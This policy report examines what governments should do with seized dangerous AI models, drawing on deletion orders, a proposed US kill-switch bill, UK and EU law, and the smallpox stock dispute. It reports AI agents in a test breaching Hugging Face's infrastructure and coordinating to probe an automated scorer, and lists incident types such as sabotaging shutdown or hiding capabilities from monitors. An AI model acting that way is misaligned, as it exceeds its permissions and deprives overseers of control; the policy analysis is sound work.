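# Should governments keep and study dangerous AI systems they confiscate?

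## What it means to seize an AI system

A government that takes control of a prohibited or dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) model must choose whether to destroy it, lock it away where nobody may use it, or let a public body run it and learn from it. Governments have argued for decades over a similar choice about the last laboratory stocks of smallpox virus, but few authors have directly addressed the question for AI models. Most conclusions about it are therefore inferences from related subjects, such as orders to delete unlawfully trained models, the protection of AI companies' files, and draft treaties on AI.

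### Weights, copying and running

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field for policymakers, describes how training sets these weights. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on narrower material to improve it at particular tasks or steer it away from outputs people object to. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The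 developer ends up with a set of files, called the model weights, that hold the final numbers and give the model its abilities.

A model's weights are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, at around one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A model ten times that size would take a little over two hours. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares openly released weights to encryption rather than to centrifuges, because inspectors can find and count centrifuges, while software spreads as soon as someone publishes it. Thieves also have good reason to want the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes them as the end product of a developer's entire investment, and warns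 that whoever obtains them could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

An AI model stored on a drive in a safe cannot hack anyone, because it does nothing unless someone runs it. Running a model, which engineers call inference, involves loading its weights into the memory of suitable chips, turning a question into numbers, and having the chips run those numbers through the network layer by layer. For a language model, the result is a set of probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the chips repeat the calculation for each fragment.

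That protection is weaker than it sounds, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. According to Barnett, a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors to train but only a few to run. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a possible remedy, developing models that run only on specific hardware, so that a leaked copy would be hard to use elsewhere. A model trained in secret is unlikely to have that restriction.

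### Taking a model and stopping one

Seizure here means a public authority taking control of a model's weights, or of the hardware holding them, from whoever had them. Governments can also take lesser measures, such as ordering a company to stop a service, withdraw a product or preserve files as evidence, but these leave the weights with the company.

Shutting down an AI system is easy to confuse with seizing it because most people use commercial models remotely, sending questions to the company's servers and getting answers back. The weights never leave those servers, as Lawfare pointed out in June 2026, so an order that cuts off users leaves the model where it was. Anthropic, for instance, kept the two models it withdrew under a US order that month. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), called the order the first government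 intervention to block a model already in use. A bill that members of Congress introduced in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Such an order would determine whether a system runs, but not who holds its files. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that only seven have binding requirements for stopping a system and none gives a complete account of what the parties must preserve afterwards.

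Seizing data is ambiguous because police often want only a copy. In October 2026 Amsterdam police took a server belonging to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian internet provider, after a US request for legal assistance. De Koning (2026), in *Amsterdam police seize server belonging to leftist internet service provider A/I*, reported that police experts were copying the contents for the United States and that the owners would get the machine back. A copy is enough for investigating what a server contains, but copying a dangerous model and returning the original would make matters worse, because two parties would then hold the model instead of one.

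A seizure that aims to end someone's control of a model must also reach the other copies. Barnett explains that developers ordinarily train on many machines at once, each with its own copy of the weights, and save numerous intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Police who seize an encrypted drive without the key may also be unable to run or examine the model on it. An insider told de Koning that the Amsterdam server was encrypted.

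### Four kinds of seized system

The models that authorities might seize differ a good deal in origin and in danger. Four kinds cover most of the ground:

- an illegal image generator on a suspect's computer, of the sort that the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out to ban;
- an unreleased frontier model that a company trained in breach of a legal limit, such as a cap on the amount of computation in a training run;
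- a model that attacked outsiders during a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models;
- a foreign state's model with strong hacking ability, which investigators find on smuggled hardware.

The image generators are already in circulation. Offenders take off-the-shelf models, fine-tune them on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and sell the results to one another, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The attack on Hugging Face also happened. Perez recounts that the company detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from; OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The other two kinds remain hypothetical, though the smuggling has real counterparts. AFP's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling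 probe* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Taiwan have been investigating whether firms broke US export controls by sending servers with high-end Nvidia chips to mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, though that inquiry concerns the chips rather than any models later run on them.

News searches up to early December 2026 found no case of a government seizing a frontier model. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) describes a police search of the social media platform's French office in an investigation that includes its chatbot, but searching an office falls short of seizing a model.

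The question is therefore how to prepare, and existing plans cover only the first steps. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's AI system speeds up AI research until the company can no longer control it. The paper recommends that the US government halt the system's development, "secure the weights" and convene experts within 48 hours of the warning signs. Securing the weights could mean guarding the files at the company or taking them away. The later steps it sketches for this scenario, a nationalised project or a treaty with China, concern who may build such systems next. The paper does not settle what should happen to the secured weights.

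### What else an authority might hold

Officers might seize more than a model's weights, because companies wrap their models in other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some safeguards are in this surrounding software. Perez explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same model, but Fable's users reached it through filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An authority that held only the weights would have the model without these filters.

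A government that seized only a model's weights might also be unable to run the model. Running a language model requires a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model works on), a full description of the network's architecture, and suitable code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes all of these, along with the weights, in its definition of an open-weight model. Investigators who find a fine-tuned copy of a popular open-weight model can download the missing parts, but for a foreign state's secret model they would have to find those parts on the seized machines or work them out.

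Training code would help a custodian, the body that holds the kept copy, repeat the training or build a successor, so a state that erased the weights but kept the code would still hold part of the hazard. Training data shows what the model learned from, and it can itself be contraband, like the abuse imagery used to train the illegal image generators. Checkpoints and fine-tuned versions would let researchers compare a model before and after a change. They may also be more dangerous than the finished model, since an early version can lack the refusals that later training added.

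Even a folder of the model's answers has some value, because it can be used to train a derivative model, which is a model made from another by further training, compression or imitation of its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. An authority that secured the weights but not the outputs would therefore leave a way for the model's abilities to spread.

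Logs may be the most useful thing an authority seizes. Training logs can help investigators trace where copies went, although Barnett warns that even tamper-proof logs would not rule out covert extraction. Usage logs show what a model did. After the Hugging Face attack, independent investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. According to Perez, the investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and were less focused on stealing the answers. The investigators could not have learned this from the weights alone. Seized hardware lets the authority run the model immediately, and may contain encryption keys or copies that exist nowhere else.

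### Destruction, sealing and study

Destruction means erasing every copy the authority can reach, so that nobody can run any of them again. The definition is limited to copies within reach because verifiably deleting weights is, according to Barnett, an unsolved problem. Even a state that had erased every copy might be unable to prove it to others.

A government that keeps a confiscated model can seal it or study it. Sealing means holding a copy in secure storage where nobody may run it or train on it. Studying means running, testing or examining the model under set conditions. People can easily defend one choice with reasons that support only the other. For example, wanting to learn how a dangerous model works is a reason to study it. Sealing the model produces no findings, though it preserves the chance to study it later.

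Keeping a system and studying it also carry different risks. A leak is any loss of control over a kept item, whether by accident, theft, an insider or the model's own actions. Thieves and insiders threaten even a sealed copy, but the model can't act unless someone runs it. Study brings that danger back, and it adds chips, staff, testing tools and a growing collection of outputs from which someone could build a derivative model. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began inside a test whose designers had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for that test, and a body studying a seized model for dangerous abilities might well want to do the same.

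Encryption could make sealing stronger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and a central or multilateral body controls the decryption keys. The proposal concerns new models, but a custodian could also encrypt a seized copy and give the key to a separate institution, so that a thief who took the drive could not read the file. Encryption would not stop people with authorised access from misusing the model, a limit acknowledged in the paper. It also would not permanently commit the state to keeping the model sealed. Whoever controls both the drive and the key could later order the model studied or destroyed, whereas destroying the last copy would rule out study.

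## What the law now does with prohibited models

The laws closest to deciding what happens to a prohibited model differ, largely because lawmakers wrote them to solve different problems. A US consumer-protection agency has made companies destroy models. A bill before Congress would forbid a company to destroy one after a serious incident. The UK is banning possession of one kind of image generator, with exceptions for police, spies and approved testers. The European Union (EU) can take a model off the market while its developer keeps the files.

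### Deletion as a way to remove illegal gains

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has used deletion to stop companies from profiting from data they had no right to use. Its best-known case was against Everalbum, a Californian company whose app, Ever, stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used them to build facial recognition software, which it sold to businesses under another name. The FTC also accused the company of keeping photographs from users who had deactivated their accounts, according to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

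Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It had 90 days to delete its face embeddings (strings of numbers derived from an image of a face) for every user who had not consented to them. It also had 90 days to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" from the users' biometric information. After each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order became final in 2021 after a comment period that drew only three publicly available comments, according to the law firm Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

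Earlier FTC settlements had required companies to delete only improperly obtained data, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a pro-business legal group. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the demand to delete models as well an "important course correction". The demand is meant to deter violations. *Position* (2026), a paper on infringement during AI training, argues that if a company can keep its model after deleting the data, it profits from breaking the rules whenever the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of a licence. Deleting the data does little to remove that incentive, because training has already spread the data's influence through the model's weights.

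The deterrence argument for destroying a seized model is weaker than it first appears, because the company loses its gain whether officials erase the files or store them securely. The FTC needed deletion because it left the files with the company and had no other way to remove their value. The argument also doesn't depend on whether a model is dangerous, since it would apply equally to a harmless model built on stolen photographs.

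In December 2023, the FTC complained that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in its shops without taking reasonable steps to address the likely harm to consumers. A federal judge entered the agreed order on February 26, 2024, according to an FTC document. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that the order banned the company from using facial recognition in its shops or online for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC required it to direct third parties to do the same, which extended the deletion effort to copies held outside the company.

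Christina Lee, a legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) that the use of model deletion as a remedy has spread beyond its rationale. Disgorgement means making wrongdoers give up their gains, and it fits cases like Everalbum's, where the company allegedly obtained its data wrongfully. Regulators and litigants have since sought deletion where the harm came from how someone used a model. Lee compares this use of deletion to a product recall and finds it often unsuitable, because many companies may contribute to a single AI system. Deleting a model can then burden innocent firms that depend on it while penalizing the culpable firm only lightly.

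Another legal scholar, Daniel Wilf-Townsend, argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that the penalty can be grossly disproportionate, because it destroys a model regardless of how much of the training data was illicit or how much that data contributed. Applied to a frontier model, the phrase "in whole or in part" in the Everalbum order could cost a developer its whole investment over a tiny fraction of the training data. Wilf-Townsend would have courts weigh the defendant's culpability, the hardship on each side and whether a narrower remedy would do.

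His complaint about small shares of bad data is much weaker when a state seizes a model for its capabilities, because the hazard is then the whole model. His last test still applies, though, and sealing the model is a narrower remedy than destroying it if the storage is secure enough.

The FTC also seems to be losing enthusiasm for strong remedies against AI companies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or drop those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that it had accused of helping people produce fake reviews. This evidence is indirect, since the Rytr order banned a service and did not require the company to delete a model. But an agency that withdraws a ban because it unduly burdens AI innovation is unlikely to be eager to order deletions.

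Even the Everalbum order let the company keep a model, or anything else on the deletion list, if a government agency requested it or the law required it, for example, to preserve evidence for pending litigation. The company then had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and under whose authority. Once the obligation to keep the material ended, the company had 30 days to swear that it had deleted it.

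### Preservation after an emergency

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would forbid destroying an AI system when officials might be most tempted to order it. The bill covers only commercial systems that were trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, are offered to outsiders, and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year.

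The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term takes in:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
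- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires injury or loss. A model could be subject to an order for hiding an ability from its monitors, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. But a forecast of danger would not be enough, because the order must be based on something that has already happened.

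The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. It could require the company to stop running the system, cut off some or all users, or shut it down. As soon as practicable, the company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data that a system records about its own operation), notify users and operators, and confirm to the department that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review, and the Secretary would report to Congress. Failing to preserve the required material, for example by erasing the weights, could bring the bill's heaviest penalty, a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum for most other violations is $2 million a day.

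A company that objects could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order. If the court sided with the company, the service could resume because the weights would still exist.

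The company would remain the custodian, and the bill sets no end date for preservation and no standard for how securely the company must hold the files. Whether the company's own researchers could keep running the model would depend on the wording of each order. An order that stopped all use would amount to sealing the model, while one that only cut off customers would leave the company free to study it and perhaps to train a successor from it.

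The drafters did not explain why the weights must be preserved. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a way to ensure that developers can throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The weights are most likely kept as evidence, since the duty also covers telemetry and the next step is a forensic check. If so, the lack of a time limit looks more like an oversight than a decision to build a permanent store of dangerous models.

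The bill would also not cover most of the models that a state might seize. Lieu and his co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would not cover that attack. The attack began inside a structured test, which the definition of a covered incident excludes, and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. An illegal image generator would cost too little to train to qualify, and a secret frontier model, whether a company's or a foreign state's, would not have the customers or revenue to qualify. As introduced, the bill deals with commercial services that fail in public use, though the Secretary could revise the definitions by rule each year.

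In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he or someone else will have to reintroduce it.

### A ban on possession, with exceptions

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it is broad enough to cover a file of weights. Possession alone is enough for a conviction, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. A minister told Parliament in November 2025 that AI-generated abuse images were already illegal but the fine-tuned models that produce them were not (Parallel Parliament,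 *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the offence targets people who optimise models to produce such images and does not aim to punish ordinary developers whose products others misuse.

As of August 2026, the government had not brought the possession offence into force. When it does, people will have a defence if they received such a model without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. Internet providers get separate protection for material that only passes through their networks. They are also protected for files that customers store with them, provided they promptly remove an illegal generator once they know about it.

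The defences most relevant to confiscation depend on why someone holds the model. Anyone may hold one to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings anywhere in the world. The intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ may hold one to carry out any of their functions, and the communications regulator Ofcom may hold one for its online safety work. In each case the person charged has to prove the defence. None of these provisions sets a time limit or a storage standard. Police could keep a seized model for as long as an investigation or prosecution gave them a reason, and an intelligence agency could keep one for longer.

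A further part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, allows for study by letting the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, make breaching them a crime punishable by a fine, charge fees, and allow the minister to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government wanted AI companies and child safety charities to check models before release. The factsheet also mentions letting suitable organisations possess illegal generators to learn what the generators can do and so prevent future crime.

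This is the closest the four bodies of law come to licensing the study of a prohibited model, but its scope is narrow. Testers may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material, and whether it can do so. Open-ended research into how the model works would need a separate justification. A government that wanted to study a confiscated hacking model could copy the use of named testers, stated purposes and revocable permission, but it would have to write new rules for what the testers may investigate.

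The new offence contains no power to confiscate or erase the model itself. The Act does introduce image deletion orders, which let a court make an offender put photographs or films beyond use, and it defines deletion as making the data irrecoverable. Courts can make these orders for several intimate-image abuse offences, but not for the generator offence. To take a generator away permanently, a court would have to rely on more general law, such as its power to deprive an offender of property used in a crime. That power determines who may have the device or file, but not whether police should then wipe it or keep a copy.

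Parliament chose a milder rule for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* bans making and supplying them, with a maximum sentence of three years, but does not ban possessing them. Suppliers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool from being used without the consent of the person depicted. That defence makes sense only if such a tool can have lawful uses, which nobody assumes of a generator of child abuse images. Most frontier models also have lawful uses, because the skill that finds a flaw in someone's software also helps its owner repair it. A flat ban on possession would therefore be harder to justify for them than for generators of child abuse images.

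### Taking a model off the market

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats a dangerous model much as product law treats a dangerous appliance. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before doing so, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any promises the provider offers there legally binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

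Article 93 does not determine what happens to the weights. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall can mean returning the system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer that withdraws an AI model still has the original. The purpose is to protect people in the EU from a product, and the Act does not treat the developer's possession of the files as a threat in itself.

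Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, so officials can study a model without taking custody of it. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which the AI Act applies to AI systems, lets authorities require that a product be destroyed or made inoperable, among other measures. This power probably does not cover a developer's own copy of a general-purpose model's weights, for which Article 93 has a separate, shorter list of measures.

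The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had a similar effect, but through export-control law, which restricts who may receive a technology. Anthropic kept the weights throughout and restored users' access on July 1.

That outcome is the best practical evidence so far for keeping a model while people argue about it. If the government had demanded in June that Anthropic destroy the models, the company would have had to train them again and could not have brought them back on July 1. The case is a limited guide because Anthropic was a cooperative company with a commercial product, and the government was willing to let the service resume. There would be no such hope of restoring a smuggled model built for attacking power grids. But officials issuing an emergency order won't always know which kind of case they have.

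### What an owner could claim

Owners can resist immediate destruction on several legal grounds, most obviously property. After the Everalbum settlement, the Washington Legal Foundation asked whether a deletion order destroys the owner's intellectual property rights or only one implementation of them. The distinction matters little to a company that has lost its only valuable copy, because a right to exclude others from using a model is worthless if the model no longer exists. The company would need another costly training run to reproduce it from the remaining code and data.

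The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose, and the weights of an unreleased model plausibly qualify. But the Court also held in *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996) that the government need not compensate an owner for property it has lawfully acquired through forfeiture. Whether the government owes compensation therefore depends on whether the forfeiture was lawful, which a court may take months or years to decide. If the government erases the model before then, it can no longer settle the dispute by returning the files, and the dispute becomes one over a very large sum of money.

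Investigators will sometimes seize systems wrongfully. They might overestimate how much computation a training run used and conclude that it broke a legal cap, or mistake an ordinary image model for one adapted for abuse. They might also take a server that holds other people's files, as can easily happen with an internet provider's machine. In US federal cases, owners can ask a court to return property after an unlawful search or seizure. The court may set conditions that protect the property's use in later proceedings, but it can order the return only if the property still exists.

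Returning the files might not satisfy the owner either. A model is valuable partly because rivals lack it, so its owner has as much reason to fear that officials secretly kept a copy as that they wiped the original. Many owners would therefore prefer the AI Kill Switch Act's arrangement, in which the company holds the weights and the state inspects. This makes sense when the company is trustworthy and the danger was accidental, but much less sense when the company trained the model illegally, because a suspect would then have custody of the evidence.

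Claims based on free speech are more speculative. A US federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about exporting encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that weights deserve the same protection. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn what a developer meant by reading billions of weights. A government would also reply that it was restricting what the model does. Courts have not settled the question.

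If weights did count as speech, *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989) would favour keeping a temporary copy over early destruction. In that case, which concerned an adult bookshop, the Supreme Court accepted that police with probable cause may seize a single copy of a book or film as evidence. They may not take a publication out of circulation completely until a court has heard both sides and ruled it obscene. Erasing every copy of a model before a hearing would be at least as final as seizing all of a bookshop's stock.

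Even a model that nobody could lawfully own may be needed as evidence at trial. To convict someone under the British offence, prosecutors must show that the model was made or adapted for creating abuse images, and its behaviour may be the main proof. The defendant's experts would want to examine the same file and might find that it was an unmodified public model. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that two copies are identical, but it cannot show how the model behaves. Screenshots and written reports cannot replace the file either, because they record only the tests that the police thought to run.

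Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), American police violate a defendant's rights by failing to preserve potentially useful evidence only if the defendant can show that they acted in bad faith. Quickly deleting a dangerous model for safety reasons might therefore be lawful under this rule. It would still weaken the prosecution, since the jury would have to take the government's word for what the model could do.

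Appeals extend how long a copy is useful, and the UK's rules on image deletion orders handle this sensibly. A court may set a different deadline for each step the offender must take, but any step that would make an image irrecoverable must wait until the time for appealing has run out or, if the offender appeals, until the appeal is over. A similar rule for AI models would let officials shut down a model and take it from its owner at once, but would make them wait to erase the last copy. Under the UK rules, the offender keeps the images during an appeal. That would be reckless with a dangerous model, so the court or a separate public body would have to hold it instead.

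These claims justify keeping only a sealed copy, which the prosecution and the defence can examine under supervision, and only until the proceedings end. They give the government no right to run the model for research in the meantime, and an owner worried about trade secrets would have good reason to oppose that. They must also be weighed against the danger of keeping the copy, because a trial and its appeals can last for years and the copy could be stolen during that time.

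Once the British offence is in force, even an acquitted defendant could not lawfully take back an abuse-image generator. The only reason to keep a copy would be its use as evidence, and that reason would end with the last appeal. By contrast, a company that wins its case over an unreleased frontier model could expect to get the weights back.

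## The dispute over the last smallpox stocks

A court no longer needs a seized model as evidence once the trial and appeals end, but research can continue indefinitely. The smallpox virus is the best-documented case of governments keeping something dangerous to study it. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, agreed in 1996 to destroy the last stocks, but two laboratories still have them.

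### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, puts its twentieth-century death toll at 300 million. A worldwide vaccination campaign ended natural transmission in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980, but the virus, variola, survived in laboratory freezers. Scientists call these frozen samples live because, as Asher explains, they would be infectious if thawed correctly. The virus's published genetic sequence and short fragments of its DNA cannot infect anyone, so they fall under different rules from live virus.

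Dozens of laboratories still had samples of the smallpox virus in the late 1970s. WHO asked them to destroy the samples or hand them over, and a fatal laboratory infection in Birmingham, England, in 1978 made the request more urgent. By the mid-1980s only two declared collections remained. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) held one in Atlanta. The Soviet Union held the other in Moscow, and Russia moved it in 1994 to VECTOR, a state virology centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia. WHO's committee on this family of viruses then recommended that the two centres destroy their stocks, as Thomas recounts in *Variola Virus Destruction Imminent*.

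WHO could gather only the samples that laboratories admitted to having. *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a New York Times article reposted by Talk With Rattan, reports that US intelligence has assessed that Russia probably hides some virus for military use. That suspicion has influenced the dispute over the remaining stocks ever since.

### Three decades of postponement

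The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, decides what happens to the stocks. In May 1996 it backed destroying the remaining samples, which *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* (Cooper, 1996) put at 400, and set the date for June 30, 1999. But according to a WHO report to the 1999 Assembly, destruction would go ahead only after the Assembly had taken a further decision, and WHO hoped to use the three years in between to build a broader consensus.

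The push to destroy the stocks seemed to be succeeding. WHO surveyed its 191 members in early 1998, and 79 replied. Of those, 74 favoured destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided. The result overstates the agreement, since 112 countries didn't answer. It also gave no extra weight to the two countries that had the virus. In April 1999 President Bill Clinton reversed the American position, after a panel of the US Institute of Medicine found that scientists would need live virus to develop antiviral drugs. Russia wanted to keep its stock too.

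The Assembly gave way the following month and allowed the two centres to keep the virus "up to, but not later than, 2002", according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). It also asked for a new group of experts to establish what research, if any, was needed before members could agree on a date for destroying it.

In May 2002 the Assembly removed this deadline as well, noting that the research would not be finished by the end of the year. Its resolution authorised "further, temporary, retention" and set no end date. The National Library of Medicine's *Smallpox* reproduces the text in full. Research had to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited", with periodic reviews. Members would propose a new destruction date once the results allowed them to reach consensus.

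African states tried to restore a deadline in the debates that followed. Namibia spoke for a proposal to destroy the stocks on June 30, 2010, according to Third World Network, a campaigning research group based in Malaysia. The 2007 Assembly instead asked for a major review of the research in 2010, which it would discuss in 2011. It also tightened the rules by barring all genetic engineering of the virus. WHO's advisers had earlier recommended letting the two centres insert a fluorescent marker gene into the virus to help test drugs, as Miller reported in *7 recommendations on smallpox*.

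The 2011 Assembly reaffirmed that the holders should destroy the stocks, but again set no date. The United States and Russia had asked for five more years, Iran objected, and the members postponed the discussion until 2014, when they again failed to agree. WHO convened another expert group, this time on synthetic biology, which includes techniques for building a virus's genetic material from scratch. The group concluded in 2015 that the risk of smallpox returning had increased.

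In 2016 the Assembly asked WHO's advisers to reconsider which research still needed live virus, and put whether to destroy the stocks on its agenda for 2019. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Director-General's report for that meeting, described a split among the advisers. It invited the Assembly only "to note the report", and the Assembly set no date for destroying the stocks.

In 2024 the Assembly went further and endorsed keeping the stocks. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the purpose is to prepare for smallpox and to prevent and respond to mpox, a related disease that has caused two global health emergencies since 2022. The next review is due in 2029, or sooner if needed. The 2025 Assembly covered smallpox only in its progress reports, and searches up to early December 2026 found no later decision on the stocks.

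### Who approves experiments and who checks the freezers

The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which WHO set up in 1999, oversees all work with the live virus. Its chair, David Ulaeto, works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and its members come from every WHO region. CDC and VECTOR each send a representative. A centre that wants to run an experiment submits a proposal, which the committee assesses and WHO's permanent staff approve or refuse. In 2018 ten continuing projects went through this process. WHO officially describes its role as advisory, but in practice it can refuse permission, according to Talk With Rattan.

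Scientists may use live virus only in the maximum-containment laboratories at the two centres. WHO's rules prohibit anyone from trying to produce live virus from DNA, and no other laboratory may hold more than 20% of the virus's genome. These rules are recommendations that WHO intends countries to write into their own laws or safety guidelines.

WHO also sends independent experts to inspect each centre, and the 2007 resolution requires a visit every two years. They normally come during annual maintenance, after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, so they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017. The inspectors read logbooks and safety procedures and examined the inventory, and CDC let two of them into the long-term storage area. They graded each problem by urgency, from those where improvement was advisable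 to those that needed immediate correction. Two people from the Russian centre attended as observers.

The laboratory was closed during the 2017 inspection, so the inspectors watched archived security footage of staff transferring material instead of observing practical work with the virus. WHO stated that CDC remained responsible for safe storage after the inspection, and gave it 30 days to produce a plan for the remaining problems. WHO publishes the inspection reports after removing sensitive details.

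Inspections have not kept to the two-year schedule. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* show that inspectors visited VECTOR in early 2019, October 2023 and November 2025. The gap of more than four and a half years between the 2019 and 2023 visits included the COVID-19 pandemic and the start of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

The United States' departure from WHO on January 22, 2026 was a more serious test. In a letter that March, twenty US senators complained that the country had lost its say in decisions about both stocks (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026). CDC staff had previously helped inspect the Russian centre, and the senators asked how CDC would now confirm that Russia was meeting its obligations. They also warned that if the United States did not comply, it would be easier for Russia to stop complying too.

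Inspectors nevertheless visited the Atlanta laboratory from April 27 to May 1 and found nothing that required immediate correction, according to WHO (2026). The visit is encouraging, but it depended on American consent, because WHO has no force that could enter either site or remove the virus. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has inspected the Atlanta laboratory twice, told the New York Times before the withdrawal that cooperation with WHO lowers suspicions of illicit work because "it keeps people talking to each other".

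### The case for destruction

Supporters of destruction see the two collections as an unnecessary danger. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who led WHO's eradication campaign, wanted possession of the virus to become a crime against humanity, so that any government or scientist found with it after the deadline would have no excuse. A rule that allows two holders makes it harder to treat possession as a crime, because a state caught with the virus can point to others that have it legally.

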